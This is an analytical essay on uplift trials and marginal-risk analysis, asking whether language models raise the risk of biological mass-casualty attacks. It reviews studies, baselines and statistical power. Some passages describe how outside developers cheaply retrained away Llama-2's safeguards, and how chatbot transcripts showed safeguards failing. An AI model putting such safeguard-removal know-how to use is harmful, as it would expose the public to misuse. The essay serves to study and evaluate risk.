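# Uplift studies and marginal-risk analysis as tests of the claim that language models raise the risk of catastrophic misuse

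## What is claimed about language models and mass-casualty misuse

Uplift trials and marginal-risk analysis are two methods for judging whether language models make catastrophic attacks more likely. A language model is a computer program that learns patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to write replies to requests. People use models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for anything from drafting letters to step-by-step help with a practical task. Catastrophic misuse is the deliberate use of a language model to cause mass harm, such as an epidemic that kills 100,000 people.

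Uplift means how much better people do at a task with a language model than comparable people do without it. Suppose 10 out of 100 people can finish a laboratory procedure with textbooks and a search engine, and 15 out of 100 similar people can finish it when they also have a model. The extra five people are the uplift. In an uplift trial, researchers give some participants the model and others only the baseline tools, ideally at random. The baseline includes the tools and knowledge people already have without the model, and the level of risk the world already faces. Marginal risk is the risk that the model adds to this baseline, while total risk also includes the risk that would exist if nobody had ever built a language model. Estimates of uplift and marginal risk therefore depend a good deal on which baseline an analyst picks.

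In July 2023, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, testified to the United States Congress that people could soon misuse AI to cause large-scale destruction, above all through biology. Matsakis (2023), in *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic*, reported the testimony and judged that there was not yet enough evidence for this claim, especially when one compared a chatbot with an ordinary search engine. Much of the later argument is about that comparison.

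### Why biological attack is the usual case

A language model could in principle help with many kinds of serious harm, but biology gets most of the attention. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) notes that, as of July 2025, every safety framework from a leading AI developer referred to biological risk. The company gives two reasons for its own focus. Unlike most weapons, a virus can spread far beyond its initial targets. Biotechnology has also become cheaper and more standardised, so the difficulty of obtaining materials protects the public less than it once did. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, observes that AI-led cyberattacks have already happened on a large scale, but he thinks they are much less likely than biological attacks to kill people and that defenders have a better chance of keeping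 up.

Biological attacks have been too rare for attack statistics to show the effect of language models. The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) puts the number since 1970 at a few dozen, most of them fairly small. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five Americans. The newspaper reports that most experts still consider a major catastrophe unlikely. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, says in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* (2026) that the record is too thin to show whether lack of knowledge or something else holds people back. This lack of evidence has led to interest in experiments on harmless substitute tasks.

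### An attack as a chain of stages

Analysts usually break a biological attack into broad stages: forming the intent to cause harm, making a plan, acquiring what the plan requires, producing the agent and releasing it. *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI* (2024) uses a chain of six steps, assigns each a probability, and compares the chain with and without AI.

The attacker has to get through every stage. So, for a person who already has the intent, the chance of overall success is a product:

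P(success) = P(planning) × P(acquisition) × P(production) × P(release),

where each probability assumes that the earlier stages went well. It follows that help is worth very different amounts at different places. Take some invented figures: planning succeeds nine times in ten and production once in a hundred. A model that made planning certain would raise the overall chance by about 11%. A model that took production from one in a hundred to two in a hundred would double it. The stage at which most attempts fail is the binding step, and help there changes the outcome most. In its own rough ratings, *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI* treats the early steps as easy already and the making and testing of the agent as demanding in time, money, knowledge and resources. It concludes that analysts should worry more about AI's effect on the later steps.

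Developers' warnings mostly assume that someone already intends to cause harm. At the planning stage, a model can gather information scattered across many sources. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risk, told Transformer that this makes "a pretty stark qualitative difference" compared with searching for the pieces oneself. At the production stage, the main concern is troubleshooting. Amodei compares this to technical support, in which a model might walk someone of average ability, over weeks or months, through a process that would otherwise go wrong. Less is known about the final stages, since most tests concern design and production. Models help least directly with acquisition. OpenAI acknowledges in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that physical access to laboratories and sensitive materials is still a barrier, though not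 an absolute one.

How much a model can help with troubleshooting is disputed because of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. An experienced biologist may know from the look of a sample when to stop a reaction, though no written protocol mentions it. If production depends mostly on such skill, a model that supplies text does little to ease the main bottleneck. But a model may be able to supply much of what biologists call tacit knowledge if it could be put into words and just hasn't been written down.

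It also matters whom the model helps. A novice has little or no laboratory experience, and an expert has doctoral-level training in the field. The public warnings are mainly about novices, but they do not all describe the same person. Anthropic writes of people with a basic background in science or engineering, OpenAI of "novice actors with basic relevant training", and Amodei at one point of a disturbed loner with neither skill nor discipline. These people would fail at different stages. Amodei worries about the unskilled because the same person rarely has both the ability and the motive to release a plague. Those with the ability tend to have careers and a lot to lose, and a model that gave more people the ability would weaken this protection. But most of the biosecurity specialists who spoke to Transformer worried more about skilled actors than about novices, because someone who already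 has the training needs much less help.

### Three claims that people run together

"AI increases the risk of bioterrorism" can mean three different things: that language models add some risk, that they add a large amount, or that the amount they add grows exponentially, meaning that it multiplies by a roughly constant factor in each period.

An invented example shows how much these claims differ. Suppose the yearly chance of a mass-casualty biological attack is 100 in a million without language models. It rises to 102 in a million when models arrive, then by another 1 in a million each year. Models have plainly added some risk, but ten years after their arrival the chance is 112 in a million, only 12% above where it began, and the increase has been linear. If the added risk had instead doubled each year, it would have grown from 2 in a million to 2,048 in a million over the ten years, about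 twenty times the original risk.

There are also other ways for one claim to be true while another is false. A model could triple the risk once, with no further increase. Or an added risk of one in a trillion could double every year and still be only about one in a million after twenty years. Evidence for one claim is therefore weak evidence for the others, and it is hard to check what a speaker says if they switch between claims without saying so.

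**Some risk.** In their formal statements, the companies mostly make this claim, and they word it carefully. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards in 2025, it said it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training to develop such weapons. In the same post, it placed the whole subject among "low-probability/high-impact scenarios" and said in a footnote that people inside Anthropic disagree about the size of the risk. OpenAI warned in June 2025 that the abilities that make models useful to scientists could also help "people with minimal expertise to recreate biological threats", and said it expected its coming models to reach the level it calls High. It conceded that its assessments rest on assumptions that are hard to test. By December 2025, according to Transformer, the company described GPT-5.2 as "on the cusp"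 of giving novices such help.

Some outsiders make the claim more firmly. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments have created a false sense of security by relying on arguments about tacit knowledge and on poor tests. Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, describe a survey of more than 100 national security experts in which 70% thought that AI meaningfully raises the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will do so within two to three years. This is informed opinion, and the question combines a judgement about the present with a forecast. The same article covers five cases from late 2025 and 2026 in which Anthropic stopped people from using its models for work that could have supported biological weapons.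 Anthropic did not regard these cases as evidence that an attack with Claude's help was imminent.

The clearest source for the claim that models provide a large amount of uplift is Amodei, who wrote in January 2026 that they might already be giving substantial uplift in several areas, "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success". He thought it likely that models without safeguards were nearing the point where they could help a science graduate with no biology degree through the whole process. He sees a serious risk of a major attack over a few years, with casualties "potentially in the millions", though he does not expect one as soon as it becomes possible.

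Amodei's figure, a doubling or tripling, is a ratio that applies to the success of people who try. Three times a one-in-a-million chance is still very small, and the number of attempts matters just as much. It is also unclear whether he means success in the separate areas or in the attack as a whole. A few months earlier, Anthropic had described controlled trials of planning that graded written plans, and it called such trials "imperfect proxies" for the real thing. A better plan does not necessarily make an attack proportionally more likely. Amodei thinks the best objection is that the people who would gain most from a model may lack the patience or interest to use it this way, but he regards that as flimsy protection.

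**Exponential growth.** In his essays Amodei applies the word "exponential" to the technology, and he faults most sceptics for "not appreciating the exponential trajectory that the technology is on". In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he wrote that scaling laws, the regularities that link computing power to performance, "predict an exponential increase in general cognitive capabilities". He added that biological risks "may soon follow" the computer security risks that had already appeared, and that risks and opportunities would "compound surprisingly quickly". To compound is to grow in proportion to what is already there, so this comes close to claiming exponential growth in risk. But the trend he cites is in capability. Inferring a trend in risk from it requires a growth assumption, a premise about how fast risk, or something that drives it, rises over time or with model capability.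 If the main obstacle is manual work that text does little to help with, capability could double several times while risk barely changed. If a new model removed the last obstacle for many people at once, risk could for a while rise faster than capability.

Doubters dispute different claims. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University, who has interviewed former weapons scientists in the United States and the Soviet Union, mainly disputes that the effect is large, though she does not call AI harmless. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, she argues that written instructions hold only part of what their authors know, and that analysts focus too much on the first stage of a weapon's development. She cites a Soviet plant that received full protocols and samples from the institute that had designed a weapon, but still needed five years, and the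 designers' presence on site, to produce it. Peppin, Reuel, Casper and colleagues, including the AI researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Sara Hooker, focus on the standard of proof in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024). They hold that saying with confidence whether a model increases the risk requires a sound account of how it would do so and a robust test of that account.

### Why test scores and transcripts do not measure uplift

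Much of the public alarm comes from two kinds of evidence that lack the comparison that defines uplift. One is the benchmark, a fixed set of questions used to score a model. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, for example, covers problems in laboratory work. Ho and Berg (2025) report in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* that expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on the test's questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's model o3 did better than 94% of the experts, as Transformer reports.

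Such a score measures the model working alone, whereas a novice using it would have to know what to ask, notice when an answer was wrong, and carry out the work by hand. The score also compares the model with experts, but measuring uplift requires comparing a novice who has the model with a similar novice who has a search engine. Ho and Berg note that a low score is good evidence that a model adds little risk, but a high score is ambiguous because benchmarks nearly always miss complications of real work. They found no strong evidence in the developers' tests that models enable amateurs to build biological weapons, but thought the tests made the concern plausible enough to justify Anthropic's precautions.

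The other kind of evidence is alarming chatbot transcripts. In April 2026 The New York Times described more than a dozen conversations in which chatbots discussed biological attacks in detail. The conversations came from scientists who had tested chatbots for AI companies. One outside specialist who read them found some of the proposed strategies "remarkably creative and realistic". The companies replied that the conversations did not contain enough to let anyone cause harm. Alexandra Sanderford of Anthropic said there was an "enormous difference" between plausible-sounding text and what a person would need in order to act.

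The companies have an obvious interest in that reply, but the distinction is sound. A transcript can show that safeguards failed to stop an answer. But the person asking was often an expert who could steer the conversation and recognise a useful answer, and nobody gave the same task to a similar person with only the baseline tools. Nor did anyone try to carry out the instructions, so errors that would have ruined an attempt may have gone unnoticed. A frightening conversation could therefore come from a model that provides large uplift, no uplift, or even lowers a novice's chances of success by misleading them with confident mistakes.

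## Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

Much of the early policy writing on language models and biology cited a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?*, Soice, Rocha and colleagues (2023) describe how three groups of three or four people, none with graduate training in the sciences, spent an hour asking chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. The chatbots, which included GPT-4, named four candidate viruses, outlined how scientists obtain them, and suggested what a person without laboratory skills could do instead. Soice and colleagues concluded that once scientists credibly identify a virus as able to cause a pandemic, language models will make it accessible to people with little or no laboratory training.

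The students could use search engines on their own devices, but no group was limited to search engines, so it is impossible to tell how much the chatbots added. Soice and colleagues called their work a qualitative classroom exercise rather than a rigorous experiment, and said they had published it because the results worried them. They also conceded that chatbots could not yet guide a non-expert through the whole process.

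A few months later, an overlapping team tried a more elaborate design. In *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) report a hackathon with 17 people, from complete beginners to graduate students in synthetic biology. The organisers told them to pose as bioterrorists who were open about their aims, and to find out whether they could obtain the 1918 pandemic influenza virus. Each participant had two versions of Llama-2-70B, then the largest language model with public weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model privately and retrain it. One version kept the safeguards of its developer, Meta, while the other had been retrained by outside developers to remove them, for about $200.

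Meta's version refused almost every openly malicious request, while the altered version nearly always tried to comply. No participant gathered all the necessary information in the one to three hours available, though one came very close. Invented facts and citations wasted a good deal of the participants' time. When the researchers tried the altered model themselves, they found that it could take a user through the easiest route in about half an hour if the user could recognise its wrong answers, which a novice would find hard.

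This hackathon compared a model that refuses with one that doesn't. The result is good evidence that people can cheaply remove the safeguards from a model they can download, but it is not evidence that the altered model helped more than a search engine would have, because every participant had both a model and web access.

### The principle of substitution

In late 2023 a critic made this objection at length in *Propaganda or Science*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong. The critic had followed up every citation about biological risk in a policy paper on whether developers should release the weights of very capable models. Apart from statements by Anthropic, whose data outsiders could not inspect, the evidence rested on the MIT classroom exercise.

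The essay proposes two requirements for evidence of this kind. Under the "principle of substitution", researchers need to show that a model can provide information that people cannot easily get from other sources, such as textbooks, videos or a search engine. Under the "blocker principle", they also need to show that lack of this information is a significant obstacle. If 99.9% of the difficulty comes from other things, such as getting materials, a perfect source of information removes only the remaining 0.1%. The blocker principle is close to the idea of a binding step.

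Gopal and colleagues had expected the first objection. They replied in their paper that models make a complex subject quicker to understand and help people judge what is feasible, and that "ease and apparent feasibility impact behavior". They did not claim that models offer information that is otherwise unattainable. The critic then rewrote this passage with "Google search" in place of language models, for an imaginary world in which good search engines arrived only in 2020. The argument works just as well there, yet few people would conclude that governments should ban search engines. However, search engines may well have added some risk, which most people accept for the sake of the benefits.

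One of the hackathon paper's co-authors replied on the forum, accepting that a control group with only a search engine would have made the study more rigorous. The team had discussed including one beforehand and decided against it. The co-author also accepted that the study did not establish that the open models of 2023 significantly increased the risk from non-experts, but still defended the concern about future models, arguing that a language model is more like a cheap expert than a library. A beginner in a laboratory mostly needs answers to the kind of questions one would ask a senior colleague, such as how to check whether a step has worked. The co-author asked whether sceptics would bet that language models will have almost no effect on ordinary biological research over the next three to ten years, and argued that anyone who would refuse that bet should explain why weapons work would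 be different.

I find no decisive answer to this argument in the exchange. One fair reply was that most of these laboratory questions are harmless on their own, so a commercial model with strong safeguards would answer them too. The argument is therefore a better reason to worry about language models in general than about open models in particular.

The word "easily" in the principle of substitution is also open to some doubt. A commenter on *Still no strong evidence that LLMs increase bioterrorism risk*, a 2023 discussion of the essay on another forum, objected that trivial inconveniences matter. Someone who would give up after a week of reading scientific papers might carry on if a chatbot answered each question in a minute. An uplift trial can measure part of this effect by including an internet-only group, whose members have to put up with the inconvenience, and later trials did so.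 But because the organisers of a trial give everyone the task, they learn little about whether easier access to information would lead more people to attempt it.

### Six steps for assessing marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) calls for a similar comparison and gives a six-step procedure for making it, adapted from computer security. Foundation models are large general-purpose models, including language models, and they are open if their weights are widely available. The paper defines the marginal risk of open models as the extent to which they increase the risk of intentional misuse beyond that from closed models or from older technologies such as web search. Applied to biological misuse, the steps are roughly as follows.

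1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have. A loner with no training and a trained microbiologist need separate analyses.
2. Describe the existing risk without open models. For biology the thin record of past attacks offers little guidance.
3. Describe the existing defences. These include controls on dangerous materials, checks by companies that make synthetic DNA, and the immunity that people already have to some older viruses.
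4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given the existing risk and defences. A controlled comparison with a search engine belongs here.
5. Consider how easily society could defend itself against any added risk. Soice and colleagues recommended screening all synthetic DNA, which would also help against attackers who never use a language model. Gopal and colleagues recommended compulsory liability insurance for developers who release weights.
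6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, for example about how quickly models will stop inventing facts.

A trial addresses only the fourth step, and its result means little without the second. In the same 2023 forum discussion, a commenter guessed that AI might raise the risk of bioterrorism by something like 20%, and thought this unacceptable because the risk was already far too high. Whether 20% is a lot does depend on the starting point. Suppose that the yearly chance of an epidemic with 100,000 deaths is 1 in 1,000 without language models. A 20% increase then adds 20 expected deaths a year. If the chance is 1 in 50, the same percentage adds 400. (Both starting points are invented.)

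Kapoor and colleagues applied their steps to seven studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found the analysis incomplete in six. The biology study, Gopal and colleagues' hackathon, got full credit for identifying the threat, partial credit for describing existing defences, and none for the other four steps. Kapoor and colleagues stress that a study with an incomplete analysis isn't necessarily flawed, but it does not, on its own, show that open models add risk. A low score is also not evidence that the added risk is small.

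The procedure does not always favour open models, although some of the paper's co-authors worked for organisations that release them, such as Meta and Hugging Face. Kapoor and colleagues found considerable marginal risk from open models that produce sexual images of real people without their consent. They judged the marginal risk low, as of early 2024, for automated searches for software flaws. They also acknowledge that the procedure cannot settle whether to release a model, because it does not weigh risks against benefits and cannot cover unforeseen dangers.

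Bommasani was also a lead writer of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the governor of California requested after vetoing a bill on AI safety. The report recommends that policymakers focus on marginal risk, with earlier technologies such as search engines as the baseline. It places AI-enabled biological attacks among the risks for which the evidence is unclear but growing.

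They add that this evidence had grown in the three months since their draft. But much of what they cite is about what models can do, such as o3's score against expert virologists and developers' warnings that their models were close to a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the developers had promised more safeguards. Test scores do not measure uplift, so a good part of the report's evidence could not meet the standard it recommends.

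### The internet, last year's model or the best open model

Kapoor and colleagues allow several baselines, and the choice among them can greatly change the estimate of marginal risk. Suppose researchers give novices a planning task, and 5% succeed with only the internet, 8% with last year's best model, 9% with the best open-weight model, and 10% with a new model. The table compares the new model with each baseline. The risk ratio is the success rate with the new model divided by the baseline rate, and the risk difference is the new model's rate minus the baseline rate, in percentage points.

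| Baseline | Success with the baseline | Risk ratio | Risk difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet alone | 5% | 2.0 | 5 points |
| Last year's best model | 8% | 1.25 | 2 points |
| Best open-weight model | 9% | 1.11 | 1 point |

A newspaper could report that a model doubles a novice's chance of success, and the model's developer could report from the same data that it makes almost no difference. Both could be right because they used different baselines. Comparing the model with the internet measures what language models as a whole have added, and comparing it with last year's model measures a year of progress. Comparing it with the best open-weight model is most relevant to the developer's own decision, because an attacker could download that model whatever the developer does.

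An example of this last comparison appeared in November 2026, when the company Reflection released Beam, its first open-weight model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rates the model's biological risk as "Limited", which Reflection defines as no material shift in the balance between attack and defence, and no material expansion of the threats "relative to comparable open-weight models". Reflection based the rating partly on a small trial that compared Beam with Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

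The trial had 20 participants, ten with each model. None had a background in science or engineering, or any education beyond undergraduate level, and they did not know which model they were using. They had five hours to write a laboratory plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus, with no help except from their assigned model, and did no laboratory work. An expert graded each plan against 14 weighted criteria, which made up 80% of the score. The other 20% depended on how far the plan progressed through the necessary stages in order.

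Participants with Beam had a mean score of 0.4, and those with Kimi K3 had a mean of 6.6. Both medians were zero, since nine of the ten people with Beam and eight of the ten with Kimi K3 scored zero. One person with Kimi K3 scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. Without this person, the group's mean would have been about 1.1.

Reflection acknowledges that the sample was small, that the difference was not statistically significant, that the trial covered a single virus, and that a written plan cannot capture tacit knowledge, laboratory skill or access to materials. It still concludes that neither model offers novices material uplift. I don't think the trial can support this, at least if uplift means an improvement over the internet, because nobody worked with the internet alone. The many zeros suggest that most novices make no progress on this task in five hours with either model. But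 for catastrophic misuse the rare success matters more than the typical failure, and one person in ten did far better than the rest. If we treat that as one success in ten, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. Ten people are too few to tell whether the high score reflects the model or an unusually able participant.

The lower scores with Beam may also be partly due to its safeguards. On a separate set of high-risk biological requests, Beam refused 64.6%, while most of the other 12 open-weight models in the comparison refused 35.9% or fewer. If refusals lowered participants' scores, the trial is weaker evidence of what Beam could do once somebody had trained the refusals away, as outside developers did with Llama-2.

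Reflection's other tests show how far the open-weight baseline has already moved. On a set of 100 questions about practical work with dangerous human pathogens, a score of 31% is enough to beat the median expert. All 13 open-weight models beat it, with scores from 48.3% to 61%. Beam came first, but only one percentage point separated the top five. Against the other open models Beam is therefore unremarkable, while against the tools of 2022 the whole group would look like a large change. (Again, these scores are not measurements of uplift.)

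### How small steps add up

If every new model only has to match the models before it, the total risk can climb a long way without any single release looking serious. Suppose that each release adds 10% to the risk left by the last one. If the risk starts at R, then after n releases it is

R × 1.1ⁿ.

The risk is about 2.6 times R after ten releases and about 6.7 times R after twenty. A rule against releases that add more than 15% to the current risk would have allowed all of them.

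Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, accept that comparing a new model with those already available can be useful, but argue that it should not be the only comparison. They warn that, with more models appearing each year, using existing models as the baseline "could easily lead to an exponential growth in risk". They are most concerned about open-weight models. A company can withdraw a closed model that turns out to be dangerous, but it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded, so each open release raises the baseline permanently.

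The arithmetic shows what such a rule would permit, not what will happen. The increase is exponential only because I assumed that every release multiplies the risk by the same factor. If each release added 10% of the original risk, ten releases would double it. If the first release raised the risk by 10% and each later one raised it by half the percentage of the one before, the total increase would level off at about 21%. Which assumption is closest to the truth is an empirical question that the choice of baseline does not settle.

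Drift is also very hard to detect one step at a time. Suppose that 10% of participants succeed with the current baseline and 11% with the new model, a relative increase of 10%. A trial would need roughly 15,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. After ten such increases, the success rate would be about 26%, and a trial comparing that with the original 10% would need only about 90 people in each group. A developer could therefore run an honest trial of ordinary size at every release, find no significant difference ten times in a row, and miss an increase that one modest trial against a fixed baseline would probably have detected.

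### Whether the baseline should move

There is also a good argument against a fixed baseline. If an equally capable model is already public, withholding a new one protects nobody, because an attacker will use the public one. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies this to open models and holds that a model adds minimal risk if it only replicates abilities that are cheap and accessible elsewhere. It would therefore base the amount of testing on how a release compares with the best closed models. Under a fixed baseline, a regulator could block the eleventh model in the series above because the total had become too high, even though blocking it would leave nearly all of that total in place. The public would lose the model's benefits and gain very little safety.

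I think this argument is correct for a single decision if the existing model really is an equal substitute. A closed model that its developer monitors and can withdraw is not equivalent to a file that anyone can keep and alter, even if the two get the same test scores. Kapoor and colleagues rightly caution that the safeguards on closed models can fail too, so the size of the difference needs checking case by case. Cost may also matter, because a cheaper model of equal ability could reach more people. Reflection advertises that Beam needs three to four times less computing power to run than many models of its class. This is probably a minor consideration for a would-be attacker who needs only a few hours of advice, but a comparison of success rates would miss it.

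The argument is weaker when many developers use it at once. Suppose two companies have each built an open model that would raise novices' success rate from 10% to 12%. The first release adds two percentage points, and the other company can then truthfully say that its own model adds nothing. If each company expects the other to release, both can say this in advance. Each company's reasoning may be sound given that expectation, but neither assessment includes the two-point increase that results. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* concedes that a comparison at the time of release does not establish how much harm a model could cause later.

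A fixed baseline would pick up those two points. It is also the right baseline for testing the public claim that language models have made catastrophic misuse more likely, because that claim compares the present world with one without any language models, even last year's. The moving baseline is a better guide to what one more release would change, so it seems sensible to measure against both. A trial would then need three groups of participants, one with the internet but no language model, one with the best open model, and one with the new model. If Reflection had included a group without a language model, and had put many more than ten people in each group, it could have learned whether Kimi K3 was itself a safe standard of comparison.

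## What an uplift trial can and cannot show

An uplift trial randomly assigns participants to work with or without the model. If researchers instead compared people who already use chatbots with people who don't, the chatbot users might do better because they are more motivated or better at looking things up. Random assignment tends to even out such differences between the groups, including those that nobody thought to measure.

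### The steps of a trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week laboratory trial that the non-profit Active Site ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants were adults with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques, and about four in five were undergraduates. Everyone took a four-hour course in using language models before being assigned to a group, so the course could not differ between groups.

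An independent statistician then used a computer program to assign 76 people to the internet alone and 77 to the internet plus language models. The internet-only group could use search engines, online textbooks and YouTube, and could read forums but not post on them. Firewalls blocked their access to every known language model, including the AI summaries that appear above search results. The other group also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Both groups worked only during study sessions, on devices the study supplied.

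Participants succeeded if they completed three laboratory tasks that together resemble the production of a virus but use harmless materials. Instruments measured whether each sample met the pass mark. The samples were coded, and couriers mixed the two groups' samples before delivering them, so the staff who tested them did not know who had used a model. Participants knew which group they were in, because nobody has found a convincing placebo for a chatbot.

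Hong and colleagues publicly registered the main outcome and the statistical test before the trial began. Without this step, a team could measure many things and report whichever looked best. Five independent tests at the usual 5% level have a 23% chance of producing at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95⁵). Researchers can still change a registered plan, but readers can see what changed. Hong and colleagues switched to a test better suited to small numbers, and they cut the pass mark for one task to a fifth of the original because participants had received too little material. They made both changes before learning who was in which group, so they could not have chosen them to favour a result.

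The result also depends on whom the researchers count. In this trial, 25 people left early or missed too many sessions, and the main analysis kept them in their assigned groups and counted them as not having finished. Excluding them would have lost some of the benefit of random assignment, because people who give up are rarely typical. On one individual task, the group with models did significantly better when only regular attenders were counted, but not when everyone assigned was included.

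### Ratios and differences when success is rare

When success is rare, the risk ratio can make a trial's effect look large while the risk difference makes it look small. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer. Access to models more than tripled their accuracy, from about 5% to just over 17%, but that is a gain of about 12 percentage points, and about five in six answers were still wrong.

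The table shows this result between two invented ones. It also gives the odds ratio, which compares the two groups' odds of success (successes divided by failures).

| Without the model | With the model | Risk ratio | Risk difference | Odds ratio | Still fail with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10 | 0.9 points | 10.1 | 99% |
| 5% | 17% | 3.4 | 12 points | 3.9 | 83% |
| 50% | 75% | 1.5 | 25 points | 3.0 | 25% |

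The largest ratio goes with the smallest difference. In that case, the number of people who succeed rises tenfold, from about one in a thousand to about ten. Reporting only the tenfold increase would hide the fact that 99 in 100 people still fail, while reporting only a gain of less than one percentage point would make the additional successes easy to overlook.

For an attack with several stages, the ratio of success rates with and without a model is usually easier to apply to the whole attack than the difference between them. If a model triples the chance of getting through one stage and changes nothing else, it triples the chance of overall success. But a gain of 12 percentage points at one stage adds only 0.012 points overall if the chance of getting through all the other stages is one in a thousand. The ratio alone isn't enough to estimate how many attacks would succeed, so readers need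 both underlying rates, from which they can calculate the ratio and the difference.

Odds ratios also cause confusion. Zhang and colleagues write that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. The ratio of the success rates is about 3.4. The two measures are nearly equal when success is rare in both groups, and differ more as success becomes more common.

Ratios are also unstable when few controls succeed. If two groups are the same size, and ten people succeed with a model and five without it, the ratio is 2. If two of the five had made a mistake and failed, it would have been about 3.3.

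### What a trial can detect

Statistical power is the chance that a trial detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. It depends on the number of participants and on how often the controls succeed. Based on pilot simulations, Hong and colleagues assumed that 18.8% of controls and 40.4% of the model group would complete all three tasks. At those rates, about 75 people in each group would have given the trial 90% power, but only 6.6% of the controls succeeded.

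Forecasters had made a similar mistake. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report median forecasts of 12% without models and 27% with them. If those forecasts had been right, the trial would still have had about a three-in-four chance of finding a significant difference.

With 76 people in each group and 6.6% success among controls, how well would the model group have to do? Call the control rate p₁, the rate with the model p₂, their average p̄ and the size of each group n. For a one-sided test at the 5% level, which looks only for improvement, the usual normal approximation gives 80% power when

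p₂ − p₁ = 1.645 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)/n) + 0.84 × √((p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))/n).

The first term on the right is the gap that chance would reach only one time in twenty if the model had no effect. The second is a margin that keeps the observed gap from falling below the first term more than one time in five. If p₂ is 20%, the two terms are about 9.1 and 4.5 percentage points. Their sum, 13.6, is slightly more than the actual gap of 13.4, so the true success rate with the model must be just over 20%, about three times the control rate. The exact test that the researchers eventually used is more conservative and raises the required rate to roughly 22%.

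A trial could easily miss a smaller effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A trial would need about 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%.

Very small trials are much worse at detecting uplift. With ten people in each group and no successes among the controls, at least four of the ten people with model access would have to succeed for the result to be significant on a one-sided exact test. The trial would have an 80% chance of reaching that threshold only if the true success rate with model access were nearly half.

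A non-significant result therefore does not show that a model provides no uplift. The confidence interval, the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well, is more informative. In Active Site's trial, the 95% interval for the risk ratio ran from 0.24 to 2.62. This range includes both a halving and a doubling, but a fivefold increase is hard to reconcile with it, at least for the novices, tasks and models in the trial. To claim that a model adds no material uplift, researchers would have to decide beforehand how much uplift counts as material and show that the whole interval lies below that threshold.

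Low power also distorts the results that reach significance. If five of 76 controls succeed, a model group of the same size needs about 13 successes to reach significance on the exact test, so the smallest significant ratio is about 2.6. If the true ratio were 2, any significant result against those controls would exaggerate it. Readers will probably overestimate uplift if they see only the significant findings from small trials, and will underestimate it if they treat the nonsignificant ones as evidence of safety.

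### Which way the biases run

More participants would make the estimate more precise but would not make the trial more like a real attack. For the RAND paper *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift trials. The problems the interviewees raised bias the results in different directions, and some can bias them in either direction.

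For ethical and safety reasons, researchers have to use substitute tasks, which are harmless and usually easier than the real thing. Active Site's participants did not have to acquire materials or set up a laboratory, and they did each task separately. This makes overall success in both groups look more likely than it would be for an attacker. If researchers leave out a stage where models would help, they underestimate uplift. On one of their problem sets, for example, Zhang and colleagues gave participants the key scientific paper, and the advantage of having a model disappeared. They suspect this was because nobody had to find the paper. If researchers leave out the step that most limits attackers, and models don't help with it, a large gain on the remaining stages may change the outcome of an attack very little. An expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues also warned that finding no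 uplift on one route to an attack doesn't rule it out on the others.

Short time limits tend to exaggerate uplift when the main benefit of a model is speed. Suppose that after ten hours 5% of controls and 15% of people with a model have finished the task, but after a hundred hours the figures are 20% and 22%. A ten-hour trial would show a tripling, although an attacker who could spend a hundred hours would gain almost nothing from the model. Short limits understate uplift if a task takes so long that nobody finishes, or if people need weeks to learn how to use the model well. Active Site's participants had 39 sessions of four hours each, which is long for a trial but short compared with the months an attacker could spend.

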